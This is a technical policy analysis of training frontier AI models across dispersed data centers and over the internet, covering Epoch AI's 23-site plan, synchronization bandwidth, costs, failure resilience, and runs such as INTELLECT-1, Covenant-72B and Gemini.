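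51,000 × 3.6 × 10¹⁷ × 0.3 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP

which is about 100 times the total for Grok 4.

That is enough to train a mixture-of-experts model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active for each token, on 2,000 trillion tokens. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model whose training details Epoch AI knew, had 2 trillion parameters and trained on about 30 trillion tokens. Epoch AI assumes the whole run is pretraining, the hardest kind of training to disperse.

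### Five seconds per update

The sites have to synchronize once per batch, so larger batches leave more time between exchanges. But the gradient from a batch is an estimate of the best direction in which to change the model, and once that estimate is accurate, more data barely improves it. Beyond a point called the critical batch size, enlarging the batch uses a lot of extra data to save very few training steps.

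The formula for this limit comes from Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, who trained about 400 language models at the chip company Cerebras. They found that

critical batch size = 0.0471 × D^0.462

where D is the number of training tokens and the answer is in sequences of 2,048 tokens. For 2,000 trillion tokens, the formula gives a batch of about 1.1 billion. The rest is division:

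2,000 trillion tokens ÷ 1.1 billion ≈ 1.8 million updates

8.64 million seconds ÷ 1.8 million ≈ 4.8 seconds per update

Epoch AI rounds this to five seconds and allows 5 percent of it, or 250 milliseconds, for synchronization. It assumes the worst case, in which the chips sit idle during synchronization, so a 100-day run would take at most 105 days.

### Adding gradients around a ring

At the end of each step, all 23 sites need the combined gradient. Epoch AI uses a ring all-reduce, in which each site exchanges data only with its two neighbors. If one central site added the gradients instead, it would have to receive 22 of them at once.

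Suppose sites A, B and C form a ring, and the model has three parameters. The sites' gradients are (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9), so each site needs to end up with the sum, (12, 15, 18).

1. A sends its first number, 1, to B. At the same time, B sends its second number, 5, to C, and C sends its third number, 9, to A.
2. Each site adds its own number to the one it received and passes on the result. B sends 1 + 4 = 5 to C, C sends 5 + 8 = 13 to A, and A sends 9 + 3 = 12 to B.
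3. Each site adds its own number again. C now has the first total, 5 + 7 = 12. A has the second, 13 + 2 = 15, and B has the third, 12 + 6 = 18.
4. The sites pass these totals around the ring for two more rounds, until each site has all three.

With M sites, each site sends 2(M − 1)/M times the size of the gradient, which is 1.33 times for three sites and 1.91 times for 23. The multiple never reaches two, so adding sites hardly increases the load on each one. In Epoch AI's estimate, half the data travels clockwise and half counterclockwise, so each link carries about one gradient's worth of data in each direction.

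In *Distributed AI fabrics*, a master's thesis from the Politecnico di Torino, Camilli used Epoch AI's model as a framework and ran a ring all-reduce with a small language model on two and four simulated sites. The measurements supported Epoch AI's division of each step into calculation time and synchronization time. But all the simulated sites were on one physical server, so the test is little evidence of how fiber links hundreds of kilometers long would perform.

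### Six petabits per second

A signal needs 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 kilometers of fiber. The switches at each site add about 28 microseconds, or less than a millisecond for the whole ring. Most of the 250 milliseconds is therefore available for sending the gradient, which at 16 bits per parameter is about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits). Epoch AI proposes links of 6 petabits per second in each direction:

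1.15 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.192 seconds

192 + 24 = 216 milliseconds

That is about 4.5 percent of the time per update.

A link this fast has 30 times the capacity of MAREA, an undersea cable across the Atlantic. But a fiber pair with 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second carries about 51 terabits per second, so 120 pairs are enough. The racks could also handle the traffic. The smallest data center, near Rockford, Illinois, would have about 1,530 racks with a combined Ethernet capacity of 44 petabits per second, more than the 12 petabits per second its two links would need.

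The result depends on dedicated fiber. Over a business connection of 10 gigabits per second, each exchange would take 32 hours. According to *PowerScale* (2026), ordinary long-distance networks have delays of tens to hundreds of milliseconds and limited, variable bandwidth. In simulations for *GeoTrain* (2026), planning software put all the work at one site when the links were slow and used several sites only when bandwidth was higher.

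*GeoPipe* (2025) rejects dedicated high-bandwidth networks between data centers as impractical because they cost too much and use bandwidth inefficiently. The objection about efficiency applies to Epoch AI's plan, in which the links would sit idle about 95 percent of the time.

An earlier estimate also supports the idea of dedicated links but implies more demanding engineering. Gherghescu, Bădoiu and colleagues (2024), in *I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One*, planned a $100 billion data center with 1.67 million chips for a model of about 100 trillion parameters. They could not find one location in the United States with enough spare power, so they split the project between the east and west coasts. They estimated that the 30-millisecond trip between the coasts would add nothing to training time if each chip had 20 gigabits per second of long-distance capacity and no data was lost, because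 the chips would keep calculating while data was in transit. With about 800,000 chips on each coast, the links would need a total capacity of about 16 petabits per second, nearly three times that of Epoch AI's links.

Lost data is the harder problem in that design. Each retransmission adds a 60-millisecond round trip, and Gherghescu and colleagues conclude that coast-to-coast training would need new ways to send data over long distances. One option is to send redundant data, so that the receiver can repair errors without a retransmission.

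Epoch AI avoids much of this by having each site correct errors with its neighbor, about 200 kilometers away on average, so a retry takes about a millisecond. If the fiber corrupts one bit in 10¹⁵, each link needs roughly one retry per exchange. That makes about 50 retries across both directions of all 23 links, but most would happen in parallel. Even one after another, they would add only about 50 milliseconds.

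### What the network would cost

Epoch AI budgets for three things:

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Laying fiber underground | 4,800 km × $53,300 | $256 million |
| Fiber and casing | 4,800 km × $6,700 | $32 million |
| Switches | 23 sites × 236 × $21,600 | $117 million |

The total is $405 million, or $410 million with Epoch AI's rounding.

The article compares the network's cost with $90 billion for building the data centers. That figure rests on a construction price of about $12 million per megawatt, which, according to a footnote, applies only to computing equipment, whereas the 10 gigawatts also covers cooling and other overheads. Dividing 10 gigawatts by the assumed overhead factor of 1.35 leaves 7.4 gigawatts of equipment, which would cost about $89 billion. (The footnote gives 7.7 gigawatts, a small inconsistency.) Applying the price to all 10 gigawatts would give $120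 billion, but the difference does not matter much because the network would cost less than half a percent of either total.

A bigger problem is that the budget omits optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back. Each link needs 7,500 channels of 800 gigabits per second, with a transceiver at each end, so 23 links need 345,000 transceivers. Gherghescu and colleagues put the price of an ordinary 400-gigabit transceiver at $1,000. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, 800-gigabit transceivers with a range of more than 2 kilometers cost at least ten times as much as short-range ones.

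At $10,000 each, the 345,000 transceivers alone would cost about $3.5 billion, more than eight times Epoch AI's entire network budget. A buyer of that many would surely get a discount, but the network would probably still cost several percent of construction rather than under 1 percent. That is cheap for a project whose racks cost another $150 billion.

Funding the project may be easier than getting permits and building it. Epoch AI expects permits for digging across state lines to be complicated, and it gives no construction schedule. Its 5 percent estimate covers only the delay to training, not the time needed to build the sites and lay the fiber.

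The power supply is uncertain too. These plants have spare capacity because they are needed only at peak times, when a data center would also need their power. Epoch AI cites Norris and colleagues (2025), who found that the American grid could supply 76 gigawatts to new data centers if they cut their power use for about 22 hours a year. A dispersed run could cope with that fairly well by giving a site a smaller share of each batch while its power is short. But Epoch AI doubts that the operators of these particular plants would be ready to commit so much capacity.

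### If the batch has to be smaller

The 1.1-billion-token batch is the least certain number in the estimate. The largest dataset used by Bergsma and colleagues had 549 billion tokens, so Epoch AI extends their formula to a dataset about 3,600 times larger. For comparison, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 was trained with batches of at most 63 million tokens.

Researchers also still disagree about the theory of critical batch size. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) argues that the original account no longer fits how developers train, and proposes a replacement. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) keeps the concept but warns that the largest batch a developer can manage may be a poor choice if it exceeds the critical size.

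The estimate also depends heavily on how much data a developer is willing to waste. Bergsma and colleagues define the critical batch size as the point at which a model needs twice the minimum amount of data to reach a given loss. They also quote a stricter formula from Zhang and colleagues, who allow only 20 percent more than the minimum. For 2,000 trillion tokens of training data, that formula gives a batch of about 356 million tokens.

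With a smaller batch, the sites synchronize more often, but each exchange still takes 216 milliseconds:

| Batch size | Time per update | Length of a 100-day run with synchronization |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion tokens (Bergsma and colleagues) | 4.8 seconds | 105 days |
| 356 million tokens (Zhang and colleagues) | 1.5 seconds | 114 days |
| 63 million tokens (as in DeepSeek V3) | 0.27 seconds | 179 days |

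The last row is probably too pessimistic, because critical batch size grows with the dataset and DeepSeek V3 trained on less than a hundredth as much text. All three rows also assume that the chips sit idle during every exchange, although overlapping computation with synchronization would shorten the delay.

Faster links would be of limited help. To bring the middle row back down to 105 days without overlap, the developer would need about 21 petabits per second on each link. Two such links would use nearly all the Ethernet capacity of the smallest site.

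The 5 percent also leaves out the extra data that large batches require. If 1.1 billion tokens is the critical batch size, the run needs about twice as much compute as one with much smaller batches to produce an equally good model. A single campus with 3.7 million chips would also need large batches to give every chip enough work, so much of this waste comes from the size of the project rather than from dispersal. But a single campus could use smaller batches without needing a 216-millisecond exchange for each one.

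### What happens when a link or a site fails

Chips often fail in large runs. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) cites Meta's figures for Llama 3.1 405B, whose training run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 3.7 million chips would have one every 50 seconds, or roughly every ten updates.

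A single campus of that size would have the same problem. Epoch AI makes the substantial assumption that engineers have already solved it inside each data center. *Agora* (2026) observes that centralized training relies on a stable pool of hardware whose failures are occasional and recoverable.

Dispersal adds a new kind of failure. In a ring all-reduce, every total includes a number from every site. If one site stops responding, the other 22 can't complete a total and sit idle until an engineer or a program intervenes. A digger that cuts one cable can have the same effect.

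Cutting one link need not interrupt the run for long if the developer has prepared for it. The ring becomes a line, and all 23 sites can still reach one another. Partial sums can flow to one end of the line while finished totals flow back. Each link still carries one gradient's worth of data in each direction, but the signal now has to travel the length of the line twice. Synchronization would take about 240 milliseconds, which is still within the limit.

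Losing a whole site also leaves the other 22 connected in a line, each with its own copy of the model. Gherghescu and colleagues calculate that their model would take up about 384 terabytes, including gradients and optimizer state. Fewer than 30 racks could hold that, and even the smallest site has 1,530. The remaining sites would repeat at most one five-second update and split the lost site's share of each batch.

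The run would then go more slowly, because the plan uses all the available power and has no spare site. An average site has a little over 4 percent of the chips, so losing one on day 50 would delay completion by about two days, and losing the largest would delay it by about four. These estimates depend on the software rerouting traffic immediately, which Epoch AI does not model.

A second break elsewhere in the ring is much worse because it splits the sites into two groups that cannot exchange gradients. An attacker could cut the fiber without touching a data center, since most of it would run alongside major highways and nobody can guard all 4,800 kilometers. The obvious way to reduce this weakness is a second ring along a different route, which looks cheap because it would add only about $4 billion even with expensive transceivers.

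The count of 23 sites also overstates the number of separate targets, which is 21. Epoch AI's coordinates put two of the plants, in Monroe, Georgia, only a few hundred meters apart, and another two, in Sayreville, New Jersey, about a kilometer apart.

### Synchronizing every 100 steps

The developer could need far less fiber by synchronizing less often, as DiLoCo does. Exchanging data every 100 steps (eight minutes) instead of every step (4.8 seconds) would cut average traffic on each link from about 240 terabits per second in each direction to about 2.4.

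If the chips still stopped 5 percent of the time, each exchange could last 24 seconds. The link would need about 48 terabits per second, which a single fiber pair can carry. A developer might be able to rent one pair on an existing route instead of digging a trench for 120 pairs.

But saving on fiber would require more compute. The experiments with DiLoCo suggest that 23 sites would need roughly 50 to 110 percent more compute than one. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman 2026) estimates a somewhat larger increase. Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, cites Epoch AI's estimate without disputing it and extends the analysis to smaller sites with slower connections. He estimates that synchronizing every 100 steps wastes about 10 percent of the compute for a model with 250 billion parameters, and that drift between the copies usually wastes far more. For a model with 160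 billion parameters, he estimates that overall efficiency falls from 60 percent with 7 sites to 37 percent with 34.

Drift does less damage in larger models, so it might be less of a problem for one with 72 trillion parameters. Even so, the racks and data centers in Epoch AI's plan cost about $240 billion, and 50 percent more of them would cost another $120 billion. Dedicated fiber would cost far less, even at $4 billion, but laying it requires time and permits.

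Rare synchronization makes more sense as a fallback. A project could synchronize at every step while its fiber was intact and switch to DiLoCo over ordinary connections if someone cut the fiber. The original DiLoCo experiment made a similar switch partway through training, although only with a tiny model.

### Power supply as the motive for dispersal

Epoch AI studied whether local electricity shortages would hold back AI and concluded that this was unlikely. It did not consider attacks, and it mentioned concealment only in a footnote, as perhaps the one advantage of networks of 1,000 or more very small sites.

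The reasons to disperse are therefore mostly about the electricity business. Utilities hesitate to sign very large contracts with AI companies because demand might fall or a young company might go bankrupt, leaving the utility with power lines nobody needs. Several smaller loads in different regions are less risky because other customers could take over the capacity. Large loads can also destabilize a grid, and even the highest-capacity lines in the United States carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances. Generating power on site avoids some of these problems, but in October 2025 Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data center with more than a gigawatt of off-grid generation.

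Dispersal would not solve all of these problems. Requests to connect a load of more than 200 megawatts take over 55 months to process, and all 23 sites are above 300 megawatts.

Epoch AI still expects companies to start by building the largest single campuses they can, because one campus is simpler to run and can support any training method. The developer Crusoe says its Wyoming site, initially 1.8 gigawatts, could grow to 10 gigawatts, which would be enough for the entire run. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer dispersal only for projects above 10 gigawatts, with sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each. Microsoft seems to be moving toward dispersal by connecting large data centers in several regions.

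In December 2025 Epoch AI described the same 10-gigawatt project as ten blocks of about a gigawatt each, fewer than half the sites in the original plan. It also said that AI compute remains easy to track when it sits in large data centers connected by dedicated fiber. Neither the smaller number of sites nor the ease of tracking is a drawback for a company short of electricity. A government worried about missiles would want more sites than the run needs, a second fiber route, and no two data centers within sight of each other. It would have to pay for these itself, because a power shortage gives companies no reason to build them.

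## Models trained over the open internet

The 23-site plan has not been carried out and would require 4,800 kilometers of new fiber. Several startups have taken a cheaper approach, training complete models on machines in different countries over ordinary internet connections. They want to pool chips from many owners, not to survive an attack, and their largest finished run used about a thousandth of the compute used for Grok 4. But the startups had to deal with real connections and failures, while the simulations and cost estimates relied on assumptions about them.

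### INTELLECT-1

In autumn 2024 the startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens, using about 6 × 10²² FLOP. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a 42-day run that used up to 14 machines at a time, each with eight H100 chips. Thirty companies and individuals supplied the machines. They were housed in up to eight data centers, rather than in homes, across North America, Europe and Asia, with connections of 0.5 to 4 gigabits per second.

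Prime Intellect used DiLoCo with 100 steps between exchanges and eight-bit updates. The 100 steps took about 38 minutes, and the time for each exchange depended on distance:

| Location of the machines | Median synchronization time | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 seconds | 96% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 86% |
| Three continents | 469 seconds | 83% |

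Epoch AI rounds the pattern to 38 minutes of work and 7 minutes of synchronization. The chips sit idle for 7 minutes in every 45, so a run that would take 100 days without waiting takes 118. A government would probably keep its sites on its own territory. At the American speeds, the same run would take less than 105 days.

The chips also worked fairly efficiently between exchanges. Overall, INTELLECT-1 achieved 36 to 41 percent of their theoretical peak, close to the 38 to 43 percent that *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025) gives for Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s. INTELLECT-1's figure is less impressive than Llama 3's, because keeping eight chips in one machine busy is much easier than keeping 16,000 busy together.

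Prime Intellect did not directly test whether DiLoCo made the model worse, which would have required training the same model on the same data at one site. It compared INTELLECT-1 with other developers' models instead. Meta's LLaMA-7B, which is smaller but trained on the same number of tokens, did slightly worse on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (35.1 percent against 37.5), and better on HellaSwag, a test of common sense (78.2 against 72.3). LLaMA-13B clearly beat INTELLECT-1 on both. Epoch AI finds INTELLECT-1 about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which took a similar amount of compute at around the same time, and considers the loss from dispersal modest. But all these models also differ from INTELLECT-1 in data and design, so the comparisons can't isolate the effect of dispersal.

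The run handled gradual changes in the number of machines well. The software dropped any machine that sent no signal for six seconds, and when a new one joined, the others paused for 30 to 60 minutes while it downloaded the model. But when 4 of 12 machines disappeared at once, training became less stable, and the team went back to a saved copy. In the original DiLoCo experiments, halving the number of workers had done little harm, but those models were tiny and the researchers had planned the change. Restarting from a saved copy wastes some work without ending the run, so the incident is only a mild warning about what a strike could do.

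### Splitting the model between machines

Every machine in INTELLECT-1 had enough memory for a complete copy of the model. The startup Pluralis Research wants to use graphics cards with too little memory for that, so it uses pipeline parallelism over the internet, in which different machines hold different layers.

Training this way is difficult because each machine constantly has to send its results to the next one. In a model that Pluralis trained in 2026, the results for one 4,096-token piece of text contain 5,120 numbers per token. At 32 bits per number, that is 671 megabits, which takes more than three seconds to send at 200 megabits per second. The machines then have to send the gradients back in the opposite direction.

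*Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) cuts the traffic between machines by a factor of up to 100. If you know that a point lies on a particular line in a room, you need only one number to locate it, instead of three. Similarly, the researchers constrain the model so that the part of each machine's results that changes with training always lies in a small, known subspace. Each machine sends about 50 coordinates per token instead of 5,120 numbers, and the next machine reconstructs the full results exactly. The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters this way across four regions, and it learned as well as one trained over data-center connections.

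Pluralis then opened its training to the public, first for a 7.5-billion-parameter model in 2025 and later for Pluralis-8B, which it trained on 500 billion tokens between 14 May and 23 June 2026. According to *Agora*, 330 outside machines took part, about 60 at a time, and machines left the run 607 times. For the same nominal computing power, the run processed 63 percent as many tokens as an H100 cluster training Llama 3.1 8B, so Pluralis needed about 1.6 times as much chip capacity to match its speed.

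Pluralis also trained a reference model on a dedicated cluster for 27,000 of the 60,000 steps, and the reference model's loss was slightly lower. This is a better comparison than Prime Intellect's, but both Pluralis models used the same compression, so the comparison measures the harm from unreliable machines and leaves out any harm from compression.

Every batch has to pass through all seven groups of layers, so when one group lost much of its computing power, the whole run slowed to that group's speed. When many outside machines later left at once, the model's loss rose, then recovered within a few thousand steps (roughly two days) without anyone intervening.

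That is a better outcome than INTELLECT-1's restart, but Pluralis had protected the run by holding the first and last groups of layers entirely on its own machines and keeping four machines of its own in each of the other groups. If an attacker destroyed every machine in any one group, the model would be incomplete until the project restored the missing layers from a saved copy. With DiLoCo, any surviving site has the whole model. A government with racks large enough to hold a complete copy at each site would have little reason to accept this weakness, unless it worried more about an enemy capturing a site and stealing the model.

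### Consilience and Covenant-72B

Two larger runs were under way in late 2025. In one, Nous Research was training Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model, with a method called DeMo, which synchronizes at every step but saves bandwidth with sparsification and a form of error feedback.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) still described Consilience as ongoing. Lidin and colleagues tested a version trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, and it scored 24.2 percent on MMLU, slightly below the 25 percent expected from guessing among the four options. It did much better on a test of physical common sense, so the training had not simply failed. The poor MMLU score can't confidently be blamed on dispersal, because Lidin and colleagues work for a rival project and nobody has trained a matching model at one site.

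Their own company, Covenant AI, did finish its run. Training Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters, on 1.1 trillion tokens took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and a blockchain system paid them. A program called a validator scored participants' updates, partly by checking whether they improved the model's predictions, and chose up to 20 for each round. Covenant AI expected each participant to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Twenty participants with eight chips each would have 160, slightly more than two racks' worth in the 10-gigawatt plan.

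The participants synchronized every 30 steps, using sparsification with error feedback. From each block of 4,096 numbers, a machine sent only the 64 largest, with 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position:

64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits, instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072

That cuts each update by a factor of 146. Until this run, developers had little evidence that such aggressive compression worked on large models.

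Lidin and colleagues report 20 minutes of computing followed by about 70 seconds of synchronization, so the chips worked 94.5 percent of the time. However, the connection speeds they give, 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads, are too slow for synchronization to take 70 seconds. Uploading an update for the whole model, which is about 16 gigabits, would take more than two minutes, and downloading the updates of 19 other participants would take ten. The figures roughly agree if the speeds are really in megabytes per second, which would make the connections eight times faster. Such speeds would still be ordinary for a data center, but not for a home.

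This design may also be poorly suited to a network of many sites, because each machine downloads every other machine's update. With 100 participants, each would need about five times the download capacity it would need with 20. In a ring all-reduce, the load on each site barely grows as sites are added.

Covenant-72B is a competent model by the standards of 2023. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, against 65.6 for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on nearly twice as many tokens. It scored lower on HellaSwag, with 80.6 against 84.3. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled. Covenant AI used different data and finished with a phase of higher-quality text, which raised some scores. Those advantages could hide a substantial efficiency penalty.

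### Why reinforcement learning is easier to disperse

Since the attempts in reinforcement learning can run separately, Prime Intellect gave that part of the work to scattered machines in 2025, when it trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that started from an existing one, QwQ-32B. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe a cycle that works like this:

1. A central training cluster sends the current model to scattered machines called workers.
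2. The workers write 16 answers to each of 256 math or programming problems, and software marks every answer right or wrong.
3. The workers upload the answers, and trusted machines check samples to make sure that the workers used the correct model.
4. The training cluster adjusts the model to make the better answers more likely, and sends out the new version.

The workers download 62 gigabytes of parameters but send back mostly text, so the large transfer goes only one way. In pretraining, every site has to send model updates as well as receive them.

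The workers can also use an outdated model, because a correct solution to a math problem is still correct after the model has changed. A gradient, by contrast, is useful mainly for the version that produced it. In preliminary tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, answers from versions up to four steps old worked as well as fresh ones.

INTELLECT-2 trained on answers that were two steps old. In the main experiment, sending out a new version of the model took 14 minutes on average and collecting enough checked answers took another 29, for a total of 43 minutes. The training cluster needed about 21 minutes per step, or 42 for two steps, so each new batch of answers arrived at about the time the cluster was ready for it, and the cluster's chips were rarely idle.

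The workers did about 4.5 times as much computing as the training cluster, or four-fifths of the total. Jaghouar and colleagues expect that share to grow. If all 16 answers to a problem are right, or all are wrong, there is no basis for training the model to favor one over another, so the workers must keep trying problems until they have a full batch of useful ones. Harder problems produce more failures, so filling a batch takes more attempts.

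INTELLECT-2 improved modestly on QwQ-32B, scoring 78.8 percent on a 2024 mathematics competition, up from 76.6, but it got slightly worse at following instructions. Jaghouar and colleagues point out that QwQ-32B had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, which left less to gain. The run is good evidence that the logistics work, but only weak evidence of how much a model can learn this way.

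Larger models need faster connections, though not impossibly fast ones. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Sending it would take seven and a half hours at the average speed in INTELLECT-2, about 590 megabits per second, and under three minutes at 100 gigabits per second.

An attacker who destroyed half the workers would halve the supply of answers, and training would continue more slowly. Destroying the training cluster would stop the run until the developer moved that job elsewhere. The developer could prepare for this fairly cheaply, because the cluster did less than a fifth of the computing and a spare cluster could generate answers until it was needed. INTELLECT-2 also depended on a central program that assigned work, which its designers list as a possible single point of failure.

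Epoch AI notes that Prime Intellect centralized its next, larger training run, INTELLECT-3. Even a leading advocate of dispersed training therefore does not always choose it.

### The distance to the frontier

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet pretraining runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest models. The 2026 results leave that gap about the same when measured against Grok 4, which took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP:

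| Run | Status | FLOP | Grok 4's compute as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Finished November 2024 | 6 × 10²² | 8,000 |
| Consilience | Ongoing in March 2026 | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1,700 |
| Covenant-72B | Reported March 2026 | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,000 |
| Pluralis-8B | Finished June 2026 | 3.1 × 10²² | 16,000 |

Grok 4 is a 2025 model, so the gap to the largest runs of 2026 is probably wider.

Epoch AI also found that internet training had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier training was growing about fivefold. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink fourfold each year and close in a little over five years. More recently, however, the record for a finished run rose eightfold in the roughly 16 months between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, or nearly fivefold a year, which is no faster than the frontier. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, but anyone who expects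 internet training to catch up soon now needs a reason to think its growth will speed up again.

The networks may be even slower than Epoch AI thought. It estimated the speed of Covenant AI's network at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, about 300 times less than a frontier data center. But the batch sizes and timings that Lidin and colleagues report imply only about 8 × 10¹⁶ with 20 participants, which would be nearly 4,000 times less than a frontier data center. Epoch AI may have counted chips that took no part in the run, or its figure may be about ten times too high.

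Experts disagree about whether bandwidth is the main obstacle. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, says in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that training a frontier model on ordinary computers is almost impossible because the internet is too slow and unreliable. Epoch AI is more optimistic in its December article, estimating that heavier compression could allow a model eight times larger than INTELLECT-1, and that overlapping communication with computing could roughly double the size again. Covenant-72B is seven times the size of INTELLECT-1, which largely supports the first estimate.

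Epoch AI doubts that the networks can recruit enough chips this decade. Enough chips exist, but their owners would have to contribute them. Folding@home, the largest volunteer project for simulating proteins, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak. In 100 days that would amount to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, half of what was used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Bitcoin, which pays its participants, has attracted equipment worth about $30 billion, enough for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. These precedents suggest that internet networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold. The companies with the most chips have little reason to join, since they can afford more efficient data centers.

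### What carries over to a state

A government that already owns its chips, or can commandeer them, doesn't have to recruit anyone. Epoch AI's main reason for doubt therefore doesn't apply to such a government, and the slow growth of volunteer networks is weak evidence of what it could do. It also wouldn't need to pay strangers or check that they had done the work honestly, and it could buy faster connections than most of these projects had.

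For such a government, the runs are solid evidence that pretraining can continue for weeks across distant sites with little idle time, even as machines join and leave. They also make a hidden network more plausible. The compute researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that only about a dozen companies own enough data centers for frontier training, so governments could easily monitor them. According to the same article, laying fiber between secret sites would attract attention. Low-communication training weakens the point about fiber, because the sites may be able to use existing cables, but it doesn't hide who bought the chips.

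None of the runs included a comparison between a dispersed model and an otherwise identical one trained in the ordinary way, so they don't establish how much extra compute dispersed training needs. The best estimates for 23 sites still come from extrapolating Google's small experiments. The runs also didn't cover training across sites as large as those in the 10-gigawatt plan. The machines in INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B typically had eight chips each, whereas an average site in the plan would have about 160,000.

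All of these projects also relied on central components. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates through Cloudflare's cloud storage and depended on the validator to choose among those updates. Pluralis ran the model's first and last layers and a service that admitted new machines. A government expecting an attack would need spare copies of each component at several sites, as it would for the syncer in Google's design.

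## Training across several company campuses

Unlike the internet projects, the largest AI companies each control hundreds of thousands of chips and can afford to link them with private fiber. Google was already training its best model in more than one data center in 2023. Since then, Nvidia has tested training a large model over 1,000 kilometers, and Microsoft has connected giant sites in two states. Companies often don't disclose how far apart the sites in such a run are, which anyone planning a strike would want to know.

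### Google's Gemini models

*Gemini* (2023) describes how Google trained Gemini Ultra, then its most capable model. Google installs TPUs, its own AI chips, in groups of 4,096 called SuperPods, and it trained the model on SuperPods in several data centers. The chips within each SuperPod divided the model among themselves, so each SuperPod held at least one complete copy. The SuperPods synchronized at every training step.

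This was ordinary data parallelism, without DiLoCo's long gaps between exchanges, so dispersal should not have made the model worse. According to Google, its network between data centers was fast enough for this, and its software scheduled the exchanges to overlap with calculation as much as possible.

Google also changed how the run recovered from failures, restoring failed hardware from extra copies of the model in the machines' memory instead of a version saved in storage. Goodput rose to 97 percent, from 85 percent in Google's earlier large runs.

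Google used a similar design for its next generations of models, with several pods of 8,960 newer chips each in multiple data centers. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that failures interrupted the run several times an hour. When some chips failed, the software dropped the affected group, called a slice, and continued with the rest. Each interruption lasted tens of seconds instead of ten minutes or more, and training then continued at about 97 percent of full speed while the slice recovered.

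Over the whole run, the chips spent 93.4 percent of the time computing, and about 4.5 percent of the steps were repeats for debugging. The chips therefore spent roughly 89 percent of the time (0.934 × 0.955) making new progress. Google attributes the lost time to faulty hardware and debugging. It doesn't compare the run with one at a single site, so these figures don't show how much efficiency is lost by using several.

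The two runs also provide little evidence about whether training would survive an attack. Losing one slice of chips slows training by 3 percent, but a slice is far smaller than a data center. In both runs, a single program coordinated all the chips, creating the same kind of weak point as the syncer in Decoupled DiLoCo.

Neither account of the hardware names the data centers or gives the distances between them, so they could be in different states or on the same street. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, a 2026 paper, describes a cluster that was too big for one building, so its designers connected several nearby buildings in a single network. They keep each copy of the model inside one building because the links between buildings can carry only about a third of the traffic that the chips could generate. An engineer would call this training across several data centers,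 even though an attacker would treat the buildings as one site.

Google has trained a 12-billion-parameter model over longer distances, across four American regions. But that run used low-communication training, and the model was much smaller than Gemini Ultra probably is.

### Nvidia's test over 1,000 kilometers

*Turbocharge LLM Training Across Long-Haul Data Center Networks*, a post Nvidia published in the first half of 2025, compares training a model at one site with training it at two. Nvidia trained Nemotron-4 340B, which has 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 chips in a Chicago data center. It then trained the model again with the same number of chips split equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometers away.

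The chips achieved 51 percent of their theoretical peak when training at one site and 49 percent across two, so a run that would take 100 days in Chicago alone would take about 104 across both sites.

Nvidia kept the delay small partly by adding up gradients within each site before sending anything over the long link. Suppose each site has two chips and the model has two parameters. The Chicago chips calculate gradients of (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the Ashburn chips calculate (5, 6) and (7, 8). Every chip needs the total, (16, 20).

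1. In Chicago, one chip adds the first numbers, 1 + 3 = 4, and the other adds the second numbers, 2 + 4 = 6. The Ashburn chips do the same and get 12 and 14.
2. Each chip exchanges its sum with its counterpart at the other site. One pair now has 4 + 12 = 16, and the other has 6 + 14 = 20.
3. The chips within each site share these totals, so that all of them have both.

The chips at each site calculate four numbers, but only two cross the long link in each direction. The saving grows with the number of chips, because the link carries one gradient's worth of data no matter how many chips are at each site. Nvidia's software also splits the exchange into chunks and sends them while other work continues.

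Nvidia measured a round trip of 21 milliseconds, about twice what 1,000 kilometers of fiber requires, so the signal probably took an indirect route or passed through slow equipment.

Nvidia doesn't report how long the test ran, how good the model was or how much data the link could carry. Without the link's capacity, the result is hard to generalize. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient is about 5.4 terabits. If a step took ten seconds, the link would have to carry more than 500 gigabits per second in each direction, far more than the connections used for training over the internet can carry.

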